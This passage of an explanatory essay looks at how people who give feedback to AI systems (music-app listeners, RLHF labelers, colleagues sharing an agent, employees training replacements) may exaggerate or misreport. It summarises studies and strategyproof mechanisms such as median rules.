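Consent alone therefore seems to change little. The earlier trainers may have reacted more strongly because they saw a reminder with every offer. But reading the notice was voluntary, so some of the difference may come from who chose to read it. A company could record who opened the details and check whether those people behaved differently before they saw the notice. If it pools everyone's data, it will mix ordinary choices with choices that some people made to teach the AI.

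### Listeners who train their recommendations

People have a more familiar reason to steer the AI in music and video apps, because they will keep getting its suggestions. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random whatever the listener did, so the researchers could vary what people believed about the algorithm without changing what they heard.

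Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. A third group, which was told neither, fell about halfway between them.

The researchers had also promised half of all participants personalised recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm more about their tastes.

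The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence of steering than the effect of the information about likes. People may press a button more often simply because a researcher has mentioned it, but nobody had mentioned the other controls. Cen and colleagues expected the information to matter more to people who were going to receive recommendations, but found no strong evidence that it did. The promise led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among infrequent users. Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, but they also have more practice with such systems.

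None of this shows that anyone gave false feedback, because the researchers had no independent record of what people enjoyed. A person who pressed "like" more often may have liked every song she marked. The evidence of false feedback comes from what people said afterwards about their everyday habits, which the experiment did not observe. Nearly half reported steering the algorithms they use, and some said they ignored things they liked so as not to see too much of them. Others said they kept several accounts for different moods or used a private browsing mode.

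### Exaggeration that helps the learner

Inaccurate feedback can help an AI learn the right thing. In the earlier ridge regression example, the teacher had to exaggerate a number to teach the right one. The listener who skips a song she enjoys may be doing the same thing. If playing the whole song would make her app fill the evening with similar ones, skipping it gets her a mix closer to what she wants. As in a pedagogic demonstration, she gives up something now so that the app learns her preferences better.

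Feedback becomes distortion when it leaves the learner with a less accurate idea of what it is supposed to learn. The same action can be a good lesson for one purpose and a distortion for another. Suppose an AI proposer splitting $10 makes whichever offer will earn it the most on average. If people normally accept $3 in 80% of cases and $4 in 90%, it expects to keep $5.60 by offering $3 and $5.40 by offering $4, so it offers $3. If trainers accept $3 only 65% of the time, it expects to keep only $4.55 from that offer and switches to $4. The trainers have taught it to make fairer offers, but they have also given it a false estimate of how often people accept $3. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would use their choices, so participants couldn't know whether it was supposed to learn to make fairer offers or to predict what people will accept.

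A helpful exaggeration can also become harmful when the learner changes. The listener skipped the song because the old algorithm overreacted. A new algorithm that doesn't overreact will treat the skip as evidence that she dislikes the song. If the company also uses her skips to choose songs for people with similar tastes, it may keep the song from others who would have enjoyed it.

### Three people and one setting

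A person who teaches her own assistant has no reason to leave it with a false idea of what she wants, because she would get the wrong result. This changes when several people share an assistant and want different things. Suppose three colleagues must choose how often a coding agent stops to ask questions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (constantly). They want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. If the system averages their answers, honest answers give a setting of 0.37.

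The third colleague can do better by reporting 1, which moves the average to 0.50. If she were the only teacher, reporting 1 would give her far more questions than she wants. Here the other two reports lower the average, so she can exaggerate without going past her target.

The others can exaggerate too. If the third reports 1, the first two both do best by reporting 0, and the average comes to 0.33. None of them can then improve the result for herself by changing her report. The table compares the outcomes, using the squared distance between the setting and what a person wants as a measure of her loss:

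| Rule | Reports | Setting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 (honest) | 0.37 | 0.087 |
| Average | 0.2, 0.3, 1 (one exaggerates) | 0.50 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0, 0, 1 (all exaggerate) | 0.33 | 0.090 |
| Median | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 (honest) | 0.30 | 0.100 |

Exaggeration does the most damage when one person exaggerates and the others are honest. When everyone exaggerates, the setting happens to end up close to the honest average, but the system learns very little about what anyone wants, because it would have received the same three reports if the colleagues had wanted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

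Using the median, the middle report, removes the reason to exaggerate. The third colleague can report 0.6 or 1 and the median will still be 0.3. She could change it only by reporting less than 0.3, which would move it further from what she wants. The second already has what she wants, and the first wants a lower setting but could only raise the median. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. The median is strategyproof on a single scale as long as each person is less happy the further the setting moves from her ideal in either direction.

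The median doesn't account for how far apart people's preferences are. If the third colleague wanted 1, the setting would still be 0.3, however badly it suited her. With squared losses, the median is therefore somewhat worse than an average of honest reports, though it would be the best choice if losses grew in proportion to distance. The median also depends on each person reporting only once. The third colleague could move it to 0.6 by opening two more accounts and reporting 0.6 from each.

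### Misreporting in comparisons of model outputs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people, called labelers, compare pairs of outputs, and chatbot developers train their models on predictions of what people prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who answer strategically because they care how the finished model behaves.

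In their model, an output's value to a labeler is a weighted sum of its features, and each labeler has her own weights. She prefers output A to output B with probability

e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

where r is the value to her. A strategic labeler answers as if she had different weights.

One of their proofs uses two labelers. To make it concrete, suppose the first cares only about brevity and the second only about worked examples. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on examples.

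| | Value to first labeler | Value to second labeler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

A system that maximises the total learns to give answer A. But the first labeler can respond as if she disliked examples as much as she likes brevity. Answer A then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its apparent total drops to 1/2 and the system switches to B. She gains 1/4 and the second labeler loses 1/2.

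The lie would be hard to spot. According to the formula, an honest first labeler would choose B over A 56% of the time, and the strategic one 68%. Golden questions, which catch careless raters, are little help here because the choice between A and B has no correct answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences give those people a reason to misreport in this way. With one of the methods, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. She claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives her influence over the features that do matter.

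Removing the incentive to distort feedback altogether can also make the outcome much worse. With k labelers, any method that does this (a "strategyproof" method) can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total value, so ten labelers might get only a tenth of it. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. A strategyproof rule has to follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may both be nearly worthless. More data does not help, because the limit applies even if the system knows every report perfectly.

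The median avoided this problem because the colleagues were choosing a point on one scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features with an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.) The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her comparisons.
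2. Surround each estimate with a range of other weights that her answers also make plausible.
3. Take the median across labelers separately for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the behaviour whose worst result across these medians is best.

The resulting method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can still make a small lie worthwhile. The most a labeler can gain from lying shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, so halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also be varied enough to show how she would judge any behaviour the system might adopt, because a lie could push the system towards any of those behaviours.

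The total value falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows at most in proportion to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features. The first term comes from using a median in place of an average. It shrinks as more labelers join, but only if their preferences are spread evenly enough for the two to converge. The second comes from uncertainty about each labeler's weights, and it grows with the number of labelers. To keep it constant when that number doubles, each labeler has to make four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many in all. The guarantee therefore asks more of every teacher as the group grows.

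These results also require that the system can adjust each feature independently. The case with two answers breaks this condition, because the only way to get a briefer answer is to give up the examples. Real chatbots face many such trade-offs. The results are proofs about idealised labelers, so they don't show how often real ones lie or how well the algorithm would work with them. Some researchers propose paying labelers in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

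### When misleading the robot costs something

A labeler can pick the answer she likes less without having to use it. But when people teach by doing the task themselves, they have to live with their choices, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can keep them honest.

Their model extends the assistance game to several people with different reward functions. The robot watches each of them act and then tries to maximise their combined reward. Each person, however, cares only about her own:

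α × (reward from her demonstration) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the robot does later).

When α is close to zero, the demonstration hardly matters to her, and the same voting theorem applies. The robot must obey one person or limit itself to two outcomes for each person to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When α is larger, she gives up a noticeable reward by misleading the robot.

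Suppose three colleagues share a robot that makes soup for lunch. The first values lentil soup at 0.5, tomato at 0.4 and mushroom at 0.1. The second has chosen tomato and the third mushroom. If the first honestly chooses lentil, the vote is tied and the robot picks at random, so each later lunch is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she pretends that tomato is her favourite, tomato wins and each lunch is worth 0.4 to her.

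If she only has to name a soup, she loses nothing by lying and gains 0.07 for each lunch the robot makes. If she has to make and eat the soup to demonstrate her choice, she loses 0.1 on the first day by lying. Lying then leaves her worse off overall if the robot will make only one lunch, but better off if it will make two.

Suppose every way of dividing one point of value among the three soups is equally likely. A useful lie is then possible in a third of cases when people announce their choice, but in only a ninth when they demonstrate it once and the robot acts once. (Fickinger and colleagues give a ninth as the share of cases in which demonstrating removes the incentive to lie. By this calculation, it removes it in two-ninths and leaves it in the other ninth.)

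Repeated demonstrations give more protection. Let R be the value of a person's favourite option, Δ the amount by which the next best falls short, and T the number of times she demonstrates before the robot acts once. If she fakes more than half her demonstrations, she loses more than TΔ/2, while the robot's one action can't be worth more than R to her. Faking that often therefore never pays if

T > 2R/Δ.

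This guarantees that the colleague who likes lentil soup won't mislead the robot about her favourite if she has to demonstrate more than ten times. Ten is a conservative threshold, since one demonstration was enough in the example.

If the robot acts m times, the number of demonstrations needed to keep people honest is m times as large. In the paperclip game, a robot with more work ahead of it gave the human more reason to teach, but when people disagree, more work ahead also gives each of them more reason to mislead. A model that will answer millions of questions has so much influence that no realistic number of demonstrations could keep people honest solely through what they lose by distorting them.

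People also have less reason to lie when they already agree. In a simulated grid world, Fickinger and colleagues computed one person's best path when the robot would learn from her path and another person's combined. The honest path was best when the other person's goals overlapped with hers, but she did better by exaggerating when the other person wanted something entirely different. She then aimed for twice the feature totals she wanted minus the totals the other person had shown, so that the two would average to her ideal.

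Even honest demonstrations may not tell the robot what is best for the group, because they show which option a person likes most but not how much she likes it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot sometimes refuse to repeat a choice it has already carried out for someone, so that she has to reveal her second and third choices too.

A designer who wants honest feedback should discourage lying without discouraging feedback in general. Adding a minute of paperwork to every rating would put off honest and dishonest raters alike. Letting people use the answer they pick for their own work burdens only the liars, who have to put up with an answer they like less. That burden has to be large enough to matter, though. In the ultimatum game, the prospect of losing a few cents did not stop people from changing their choices.

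### When a successful lesson is a loss

An employee whose company asks her to train an AI to do her job may be worse off if she teaches it well. The break-even rule assumes that the teacher benefits from what the assistant learns, but here the company gets the savings and she may lose her job.

As before, a lesson takes effort t and works with probability λ. Suppose that a successful lesson raises her chance of losing her job by q, and that losing the job would cost her L. The company can't offset this with a flat fee. She would receive the same fee for a careless lesson, which would take less effort and leave her job safer. If the company instead pays a bonus B only when the AI learns the task, she gains from teaching when

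λ(B − qL) > t.

Suppose losing the job would cost her $20,000, and a successful lesson raises the chance of that by ten percentage points. Suppose also that she values the effort of teaching at $100 and the lesson works half the time. The bonus then has to exceed $2,200. If the company credibly promises to keep her on, so that the added risk is only one percentage point, the bonus only has to exceed $400. Making the lesson easier to give would help much less, because the effort accounts for only $200 of the $2,200.

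The sum also depends on her colleagues. If nine others could teach the AI the same task, refusing would hardly protect her, so q is small and she might accept a modest bonus. Each of the ten could reason this way, and together they could lose far more than the company paid them. Somebody teaches the AI because most of the harm falls on others, whereas nobody wrote the useful rule in the shared instruction file because most of the benefit went to others.

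People whose published work trains AI can also hold back new work. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study of how AI can change people's willingness to share their work online, and concludes that the findings raise questions about the future supply of training data.

The calculation shows what would pay the employee, but she may not act on it. The participants in the ultimatum game taught an AI to be fair when they had nothing to gain from it, and some employees may teach well out of habit or pride in their work. Asking employees about their intentions would not settle whether they are teaching well, because anyone withholding a lesson has good reason not to admit it. A company or researcher could learn more by offering a job guarantee to a randomly chosen half of the teachers and then testing each AI on new tasks. If the AIs with protected teachers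 did clearly better, fear of replacement would be the likely reason the others did worse, since both groups of teachers would have had the same work to teach and the same time to teach it.
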